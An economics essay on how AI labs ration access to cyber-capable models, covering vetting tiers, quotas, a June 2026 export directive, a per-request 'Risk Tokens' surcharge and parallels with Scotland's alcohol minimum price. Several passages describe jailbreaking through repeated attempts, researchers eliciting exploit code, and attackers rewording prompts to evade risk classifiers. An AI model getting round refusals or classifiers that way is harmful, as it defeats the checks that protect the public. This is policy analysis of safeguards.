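| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | OpenAI's review of the organisation and its intended use | Authorised security tests, advanced research on flaws |

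Red approval gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in August without announcing a price. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue approval. Blue approval removes the external filters from Sol, but the model itself still refuses most such requests.

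Those figures measure the models' willingness to help more than their skill. On a harder test of building exploits for the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Sol with Blue approval did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. So for some jobs, Red approval gives customers permission to use an ability that Sol already has. OpenAI has since added a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval even for Red customers.

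### The June 2026 restriction

Governments can also decide who may buy. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

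Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and that Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners.

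For 18 full days, the public could not buy Fable 5 at any price. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 at half the price per token. If they had all moved the same work there, token volume would have stayed the same and the lab's revenue from them would have halved. A manager who saw only those totals might conclude that demand was completely inelastic, when customers had switched because they could no longer buy Fable 5.

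The restriction may have prevented little misuse. It followed a report from Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. For that task, the substitutes were as good as Fable 5, so users who wanted this kind of help lost nothing. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and it also trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

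OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives Sol's listed price when only partners approved by the US government could buy it. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the government's concerns about cybersecurity delayed the general release by weeks. Sol's price was the same before and after that release, so any jump in sales came from the larger number of eligible buyers.

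### When a quota binds

A lab can also limit how much its approved customers use. Let K be the most tokens it will sell in a month, and D(P) the number customers want at price P. Then

tokens sold = the smaller of K and D(P)

The quota binds when customers want more than K tokens. Sales then stay at K as the price rises, so revenue, P × K, rises in proportion to the price until customers want only K tokens.

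Suppose approved customers would buy 400 billion tokens a month at $10 per million, their demand has a constant price elasticity of −2, and the lab sells at most 100 billion tokens a month.

| Price per million | Tokens wanted | Tokens sold | Revenue with quota | Revenue without quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 400 billion | 100 billion | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
| $15 | 178 billion | 100 billion | $1.5 million | $2.7 million |
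| $20 | 100 billion | 100 billion | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| $25 | 64 billion | 64 billion | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| $40 | 25 billion | 25 billion | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

The quota stops binding at $20, because doubling the price cuts demand to a quarter. In general, with a constant elasticity e, a starting price P₀ and a starting demand D₀, it stops binding at

P₀ × (D₀/K)^(1/|e|)

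Revenue doubles when the price rises from $10 to $20, so demand would count as inelastic under the revenue rule, although the customers are very sensitive to price. The manager could correctly infer that volume had not changed, but would be wrong to expect the same from the next increase, since going from $20 to $25 cuts volume by 36% and revenue by 20%. Someone who compared only $10 with $40 would find equal revenue and conclude that the elasticity was −1.

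When a quota is binding, raising the price can even increase misuse. Suppose 1% of the tokens wanted at $10 are for misuse, because some attackers got through the vetting, and the lab shares out its 100 billion tokens in proportion to what each customer wants. Misusers want 4 billion tokens and get 1 billion. If the price doubles, legitimate demand falls from 396 billion tokens to 99 billion, but misusers have an elasticity of only −0.5 and still want 2.8 billion. Total demand now barely exceeds the quota, so misusers get nearly all the tokens they want. Misuse volume almost triples while total volume stays the same.

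This can't happen if every customer has a separate allowance, because one customer's cutback then frees nothing for another. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 apply to the number of users, but each user can run many agents, so token use can still rise or fall with the price.

### Prices and quantities under uncertainty

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a planner should control an activity by setting a price or ordering a quantity. With perfect information the choice makes no difference, because the planner can find the price that produces any desired quantity. Under uncertainty, a planner who sets a price doesn't know what quantity will result. Weitzman gave the extreme example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering to pay for flights would attract the cheapest suppliers, but it would be a disaster if too few planes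 came, so it is better to order the number needed.

The choice depends on two slopes. Let b be how fast the value of an extra unit of use falls as use grows, and h how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. If both change at a steady rate and only demand is uncertain, then

expected advantage of a price over a quota = (b − h) × variance of use ÷ 2

where the variance is that of use under the fixed price. A price does better when b is larger and a quota does better when h is larger. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, applies the same test to pollution, comparing the slope of the marginal benefit of control with the slope of its marginal cost.

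Suppose a lab sets a fixed price at which it is equally likely to sell 80 billion or 120 billion tokens a month, for an average of 100 billion. Each extra billion tokens is worth $1,000 less than the one before. Compared with a quota of 100 billion, the fixed price produces an average gain of $200,000 a month, because customers can buy more in months when tokens are worth more to them.

If the harm from an extra billion rises by $3,000 for each billion in use, the same swings add $600,000 of harm, because harm increases more in a busy month than it decreases in a quiet one. The quota is then better by $400,000 a month. If the harm from an extra billion rises by only $500 for each billion, the swings add $100,000 of harm and the price is better by $100,000 a month.

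In cybersecurity, harm could plausibly rise steeply with the number of flaws discovered. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. While maintainers keep up, they fix each new flaw before many attackers can use it. Once they fall behind, each extra flaw stays open, so a sudden surge in discoveries could do far more damage than the same number spread over time.

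The slope test is a poor guide to disasters that need only one success, because each later success adds less harm than the first. To prevent such a disaster, the lab needs to keep the dangerous group out altogether, and a quota of 100 billion tokens shared among all customers does that no better than a price.

Weitzman's basic model also ignores differences between users. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not which buyers cause it. For harmful goods, the policy that does best in the worst case is a ceiling on each person's consumption, like the US limits on buying pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that people also use to make methamphetamine.

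A uniform tax or subsidy can be better if the regulator knows how buyers' eagerness relates to their effect on others. Kang's main examples are beneficial goods such as vaccines. For harmful goods, the same reasoning favours a tax when the least eager buyers do the most harm, because they stop buying first when the price rises. Well-funded, determined attackers are the opposite case, which points to a ceiling on purchases. But a lab would need identity checks to enforce a ceiling per person, since buyers can open many accounts, as the developers who copied Claude did with thousands of fraudulent ones.

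### Defenders left outside

Vetting excludes people who would use the model well. When Anthropic had about 200 organisations in its Glasswing programme, it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 needed them, 99.9% were outside the programme. A price cut doesn't help defenders who can't get approval.

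Anthropic has responded by widening access in stages. From August, business customers could use Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much safer than direct access, because the customer can't instruct the model to do anything else. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

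The October programme goes further, but some defenders still lack access. Anthropic considers the risk that a government could force a customer to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. That delay could matter more than the cost of tokens to a company under attack.

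Selling to the highest bidder would exclude people too. Weitzman's *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective* (1977) found that prices are better at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal, while rationing is better when needs are similar and incomes are unequal. Defenders' needs vary widely, which favours prices, but their budgets range from a bank's to a volunteer's, which favours rationing. Credits help with the unequal budgets if the lab gives them to the right people.

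### Who decides

A lab that chooses its customers also influences which security companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now gives companies in the industry a competitive advantage, as do talent, data and infrastructure. Glasswing's first partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A rival without access had to compete using a weaker model.

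Outsiders could not easily judge whether the selection was fair, because Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The criteria published in October are an improvement, because a rejected company can see what evidence it lacked and reapply after seven days. But Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

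Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. So far, the main outside check is the US government, which helps review Specialized applications. This shifts some power from the lab to the government without making that power much more accountable. The June directive did not include details of the security concern, and Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

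### Imperfect checks and leaks

Identity checks can establish who someone is but not what they intend, and they sometimes fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the people affected, who had to apply again. It did not announce how many people this involved or whether any had misused the access.

Even an imperfect check on applicants can be much more selective than a higher price. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants intend harm, and the lab rejects 95% of them along with 10% of the honest applicants. It admits five malicious applicants and turns away 9,990 honest ones, which is about 105 honest applicants for each malicious one it stops. To cut misuse by 95% through price alone, at an elasticity of −2, the lab would have to multiply its price by about 4.5. If honest customers were equally sensitive to price, their use would also fall by 95%.

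These rejection rates are invented, and a patient state agency might pass the checks far more often than a lone criminal. Both labs therefore keep monitoring customers after approving them. Anthropic requires most of them to let it store their data for this purpose, though some organisations are exempt.

Secrets can also leak. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that the first public description of Mythos came from a draft blog post that Anthropic exposed through a misconfigured publishing system. The leak revealed the company's plans without giving anyone access to the model, but it shows that a lab handling dangerous capabilities can make ordinary mistakes.

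A stolen key to an approved account would be more serious, because the thief would get a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic now makes Defense customers replace their API keys at least every seven days. In some of the worst reported thefts of AI access, usage reached $100,000 a day. At that rate, a thief could still use $700,000 of tokens before a new key expired. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for this kind of access on December 15.

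## Charging more for risky requests

Vetting sorts customers, but one customer can send both harmless and dangerous requests. A lab could instead price each request by its risk. An investment firm has proposed such a scheme, called Risk Tokens. Nobody has tested it on a model, but economists have studied the underlying problem for decades, and Scotland has had a similar pricing policy for alcohol since 2018.

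### The Risk Tokens proposal

Under the scheme, a lab's classifiers would score the risk of each prompt and answer, and the lab would multiply its normal token price accordingly. A general question about how proteins fold would cost the usual amount, while one about making a toxin or a more dangerous virus would cost far more. A question that combined several risky subjects would cost more still. The price would also climb exponentially for a user who kept trying to get around refusals.

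The firm took the idea partly from cryptocurrencies, where fees make some attacks too expensive. When transactions on the Solana network were too cheap, spammers repeatedly slowed it down for everyone. Jailbreaking can also require many requests. The firm estimates that a successful jailbreak takes 50 to 500 attempts, which now cost a few dollars in total, and expects exponential pricing to raise that cost to hundreds or thousands of dollars.

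The proposal doesn't set a rate of increase. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and each flagged attempt costs 5% more than the one before.

| Attempts | Flat price | Rising price, one account | Rising price, new account every 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1 | $4 | $4 |
| 100 | $2 | $52 | $8 |
| 200 | $4 | $6,917 | $17 |
| 500 | $10 | $16 billion | $42 |

Nobody would pay $16 billion, so for a single account the rising price works like a limit on attempts. But an attacker with ten accounts pays $42. A lab would therefore need identity checks to make the rising price effective, as it would for a per-person quota.

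The charges would also create a record. Someone who spent heavily on risky requests would stand out, and outsiders could count how many risky tokens each lab had sold. A user's record might eventually affect what else they could buy.

A more ambitious version would base the price on the model's internal computation. Researchers can sometimes trace which concepts a model activates while answering, so a lab might detect dangerous reasoning behind an innocent-looking prompt. The firm acknowledges that this takes a person several hours even for a short prompt, so only the classifier version is practical for now.

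### The best uniform charge

A targeted charge is worthwhile only if it works better than raising the price for everyone. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best uniform charge when users differ in how much they harm others.

Let t be the charge on top of what a unit costs to supply, h_i the harm to others from one more unit used by group i, and q_i′ the change in that group's use when the charge rises by a dollar. A user who gives up a unit after a small rise in the charge valued it at about its cost plus t. Society loses that value, but saves the cost and avoids the harm, for a net gain of h_i − t. At the best charge, the gains and losses from a further small rise cancel out:

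Σ(h_i − t) q_i′ = 0

t = Σ h_i q_i′ / Σ q_i′

The best charge is therefore an average of the harms, weighted by how much each group cuts its use. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012) explains the weighting with road tolls. A toll that mainly keeps low-polluting drivers off the road is less useful and should be lower.

Suppose each extra dollar per million tokens removes 10 million harmless tokens and 1,000 harmful ones. Counting in units of a million tokens, that is 10 harmless units and 0.001 harmful units. If a harmful unit does $1 million of damage, then

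t = (10 × $0 + 0.001 × $1,000,000) / 10.001 ≈ $100

This charge removes 10,000 harmless units for every harmful one. The lab in earlier examples spends $3 to process a million tokens and sells them for $10. The charge would raise that price to about $103.

The best charge depends heavily on how misusers respond to it. If each dollar removed only 0.0001 harmful units, the best charge would be $10. If misusers ignored the price, the best charge would be zero, however much damage they did, because any charge would only drive away harmless use. A lab can't tell from its revenue how much misusers respond.

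The formula also counts a misuser's own gain as a benefit to society, which many people would reject. Leaving that gain out would make little difference here, because the gain from the last harmful unit is about $100 and the damage is $1 million.

A more serious problem arises when users compete for limited capacity. Diamond found that the charge should then be lower if the most harmful users care little about price but a lot about congestion, because a high price drives other users away and frees capacity for the harmful ones. In an example from Struyven, two drivers slow each other down, but the toll deters only one. Raising the price of driving by 10% cuts that driver's travel by 17% and increases the other's by 16%, and the best toll is zero. Misusers could benefit in the same way if they shared a quota with legitimate customers who cut back.

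### What targeting adds

Now suppose the lab charges only for requests that its classifier flags, and the classifier flags 90% of harmful use and 1% of harmless use. Each dollar of the charge then removes 0.1 harmless units and 0.0009 harmful ones. The table applies Diamond's formula to both cases, assuming each further dollar removes the same amount.

| | Charge on all use | Charge on flagged use |
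|---|---|---|
| Best charge per million tokens | $100 | $8,920 |
| Harmless units removed | 1,000 | 892 |
| Harmful units removed | 0.1 | 8 |
| Net benefit | $50,000 | $4 million |

The targeted charge prevents 80 times as much harm and removes slightly less legitimate use. That is a strong argument for targeting, even with an imperfect classifier. But more than 99% of the use it removes is still harmless, so the lab would learn very little about misuse from a fall in flagged requests.

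The comparison also assumes that misusers don't adapt. If they learned to rephrase their requests so that the classifier caught only 9% of them instead of 90%, the net benefit would fall to about $40,000, which is less than the uniform charge would yield.

### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

Alcohol offers evidence on charges of this kind because a minority of heavy drinkers causes much of the harm and buys in the same market as everyone else. On May 1, 2018, Scotland made it illegal to sell alcohol for less than 50 pence a unit (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). Shops had been selling just under half of their alcohol below that price, according to Public Health Scotland's *Evaluating the impact of minimum unit pricing for alcohol in Scotland* (2023). Pubs already charged about twice as much, so the policy hardly affected them.

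The price floor is a targeted charge because heavy drinkers favour cheap alcohol. In *Price Floors and Externality Correction*, Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2020) compared the shopping of more than 30,000 households across Scotland, which introduced the floor, and England, which did not. Before the floor, the heaviest drinkers bought about 70% of their alcohol at prices below the new minimum, and the lightest about 40%. After it took effect, the average price in Scotland rose by about 5% and households bought 11% less alcohol. Households that had bought 5 units per adult a week cut back by 6%, and those that had bought 30 cut back by 12%.

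Public Health Scotland found a smaller fall of 3% in total sales. Its figure includes pub sales, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

The effect on deaths was much larger than the effect on sales. Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, compared Scotland with England until the end of 2020. They estimated that the policy cut deaths caused entirely by alcohol by 13.4% (plausible range 8.3% to 18.4%), or 156 a year. The estimated 4.1% fall in hospital admissions was not statistically significant. The reduction in deaths is relative to what would have happened without the policy, as the actual death rate rose in both countries from late 2019.

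Deaths fell by about an eighth, but retailers could not have guessed this from their accounts. They generally found that higher prices made up for the lost sales, so their revenue barely changed. Total sales volume was also a poor guide, because it fell by 3% while the people most at risk cut back by more.

### Dependent drinkers

The results are less encouraging for people who are dependent on alcohol. Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy on people*, interviewed 706 people in treatment in Scotland and northern England, in three rounds before and after the policy began. The share of the Scottish group paying less than 50 pence a unit on average fell from 61% to 6% within months, so the policy clearly affected what they paid. But it had no significant effect on how much they drank. They drank an average of 188 units a week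 before the policy, 168 a few months after it began and 192 about a year later, and the English group's average fell and rose similarly.

The study could easily have missed a modest effect. Its planned sample was large enough to detect a 20% fall in drinking, but recruitment fell short. It also included only people in treatment, so it would have missed anyone who cut down enough not to need treatment. Wyper and colleagues found that deaths from alcohol dependence fell by 23%, with a wide range of 6% to 37%, although hospital admissions for it rose by 7%.

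Public Health Scotland found limited evidence that dependent people drank less, and concluded that some of those with little money came under more financial pressure. It recommended treatment and support for dependent people. If determined misusers resemble dependent drinkers, a lab that charged them more might collect more money without changing what they do.

### Taxing the drinks that heavy drinkers prefer

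Governments can also target the type of drink. Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2018), in *Tax design in the alcohol market*, applied Diamond's formula to purchases by 11,634 British households. The 3% of households that drank most bought 20% of the alcohol. They were the least sensitive to price in percentage terms, with an elasticity of total alcohol demand of −0.96, compared with −2.26 for the lightest drinkers.

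But Diamond's formula depends on how many units each group gives up, not on percentages. The heaviest group bought 35 drinks per adult a week and the lightest 1.7. A 1% rise in all alcohol prices would therefore cut weekly consumption by about 0.34 drinks per adult in the heaviest group and 0.04 in the lightest. A group with inelastic demand can still account for much of the drop in purchases if it buys enough.

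Strong spirits were the best targets. Heavy drinkers got more than four times as much alcohol from them as lighter drinkers did, and most of the alternatives were weaker. Raising the price of weak cider led heavy drinkers to buy slightly more alcohol in total, because they switched to stronger drinks. A lab could make the same mistake if a surcharge on one kind of request pushed misusers towards a more dangerous method.

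Assuming that heavy drinkers caused 80% of the harm, well-chosen tax rates for eight types of drink closed only 10% of the gap between the best single tax and an ideal tax set for each household, because the type of drink is a weak indicator of who is buying it.

### How far the comparison holds

In both the alcohol and AI markets, a minority of customers cause harm, and a seller can charge more for something that minority favours. The alcohol studies show that this can reduce harm much more than it reduces sales. But AI misuse differs from heavy drinking in ways that mostly weaken the case for a surcharge.

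Heavy drinkers do most of the damage from alcohol and have to buy a lot of it, so a higher price adds a lot to their spending. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon might need so few tokens that a higher price would add very little. The harm from drinking also builds up over years, and the fall in deaths in Scotland came from chronic conditions such as liver disease. Deaths from sudden causes such as intoxication did not fall measurably. A catastrophic attack needs to succeed only once, so it is more like these sudden causes than the chronic conditions.

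Alcohol is also easier to classify than a request, which a misuser can reword to look harmless. A shop can calculate the minimum price from the label, and the customer can't disguise the drink at the till.

Finally, every shop in Scotland had to obey the price floor. The main way to avoid it was to shop in England. Some households near the border did, so Griffith and colleagues left out those within 50 kilometres of it, which removed only 1% of the sample. By contrast, every API customer can reach a rival model as easily as the one that has become expensive.

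Scotland's experience also suggests that a lab would have to keep adjusting the charge. In *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*, Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026) point out that a minimum price has to rise with inflation to stay effective. Scotland raised its minimum price to 65 pence in September 2024. A surcharge per token could lose its effect much faster, because newer models need fewer tokens to do the same job.

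### When to charge instead of refusing

A classifier good enough to set a price could also be used to refuse the request. The firm argues that charging more for riskier requests would deter misuse and still allow legitimate research, whereas refusing them stops both. Whether pricing is better than refusal depends on how the attacker responds.

Suppose a lab flags 10,000 requests, one of which will cause serious harm if the model answers it. Half the honest users would get $500 of value from an answer and half would get $20. The lab can answer at the normal price, charge $100 extra per request, or refuse them all. The table shows the value to honest users minus the harm. It leaves out the charge, which only moves money from users to the lab.

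| Policy | If the harm is $1 million | If the harm is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal price | $1.6 million | −$7.4 million |
| $100 charge, attacker pays | $1.5 million | −$7.5 million |
| $100 charge, attacker gives up | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

The charge is the best policy only if the attacker gives up. If the attacker pays, the charge would drive away only the honest users who value an answer at $20. The lab would then do better to answer everyone at the normal price when the harm is small, and to refuse everyone when it is large.

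So a surcharge makes most sense for ambiguous requests with legitimate uses, when the likely attackers are short of money or after a small profit. The smart-contract thief with a 6% margin would be a good target. Requests for help finding software flaws might qualify, since security staff send many of them. Requests for a complete pathogen recipe would not, because hardly anyone needs one and the harm could be enormous.

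### Rich attackers and poor researchers

A well-funded attacker could pay the higher price, and a state espionage group probably would. The firm's best response is to check the spending record, which might reveal an attacker the price did not deter.

A user's record of flags can be much more reliable than a single flag. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of a misuser's requests and 0.1% of an honest user's, each request independently, and both people send 100. If the lab investigates anyone with at least three flags, it would catch the misuser 88% of the time and investigate about one in 6,700 honest users. With one misuser among 10,000 users, it would investigate between one and two honest people on average, and probably the misuser.

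But the lab could count flags without charging for them. Charging is more useful than counting only if the bill alerts someone who wouldn't otherwise look, such as the owner of a stolen account whose costs suddenly jump. The calculation also assumes that honest users are all alike. A virologist might trigger the classifier every day, and an attacker who needs only a few answers might never reach three flags.

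The surcharge could also shut out researchers with little money. At $100 a request, a university group that sent 500 flagged requests a month would owe $50,000. The firm recognises that Risk Tokens could limit some research to rich institutions, and suggests free allowances and grants for institutions and individuals. To give these to the right people, the lab would have to check who the applicants were and what they were working on. It could then offer vetted access at the normal price to those who passed, and the surcharge would apply mainly to people who had not applied or had failed the checks.

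### Mistakes and incentives

Wrongly flagging a request does less damage if the user can pay to continue than if the request is refused. But a company that sent a million harmless requests a month would owe an extra $100,000 a month if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of them and each cost $100 to continue. Software agents now do much of this work, so the company might not find out until the bill arrived. The firm suggests starting with narrow, high-consequence fields such as biology, which would at least limit how many customers faced such bills.

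Customers would want to see the price before paying, but showing it would also help attackers. The price would reflect how risky the classifier rated a prompt, so an attacker could keep rewording the prompt until the price dropped. A refusal gives an attacker less to work with because it shows only that the prompt failed. The lab could hide the charge until the end of the month, but the charge would not deter anyone before then.

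The proposal does not directly solve the last problem, that the lab would earn money from risky use. Under the revenue rule, a surcharge on flagged requests raises the most money when demand for them is inelastic, which is also when it deters the fewest people. Suppose a lab earns $100,000 a month from flagged requests and multiplies their price by ten. If demand has an elasticity of −0.2, flagged use falls by 37% and revenue from it rises to about $631,000. If the elasticity is −1.5, use falls by 97% and revenue drops to about $32,000. A manager with a revenue target would prefer the first result, and might also be slow to fix a classifier that flagged too many harmless requests.

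Scotland accepted a similar drawback. The extra money from its minimum price goes to sellers, whereas revenue from a tax would have gone to the government. Griffith and colleagues simulated both policies for the whole UK, setting the tax to reduce total purchases by as much as the minimum price did.

| | Minimum price | Tax on alcohol content |
|---|---|---|
| Change in light drinkers' weekly units | −0.27 | −0.42 |
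| Change in heavy drinkers' weekly units | −1.94 | −1.38 |
| Change in tax revenue per year | −£371 million | +£565 million |
| Change in sellers' profits per year | +£293 million | None |

The tax would be the better policy if every unit of alcohol did equal harm, but the minimum price would be better by £470 million a year if heavy drinkers caused 85% of the harm, even counting the sellers' extra profits as worth nothing. Good targeting can therefore justify a minimum price even though sellers keep the extra money.

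Alcohol sellers, however, don't decide which drinks the minimum price applies to, while a lab would control both the classifier and the surcharge. The lab could remove much of the temptation to flag too many requests by giving the surcharge revenue away, for example to the volunteers who maintain free software, and by letting an outside auditor check what the classifier flags. Anthropic already charges for some refused requests, which raises a small version of this problem.
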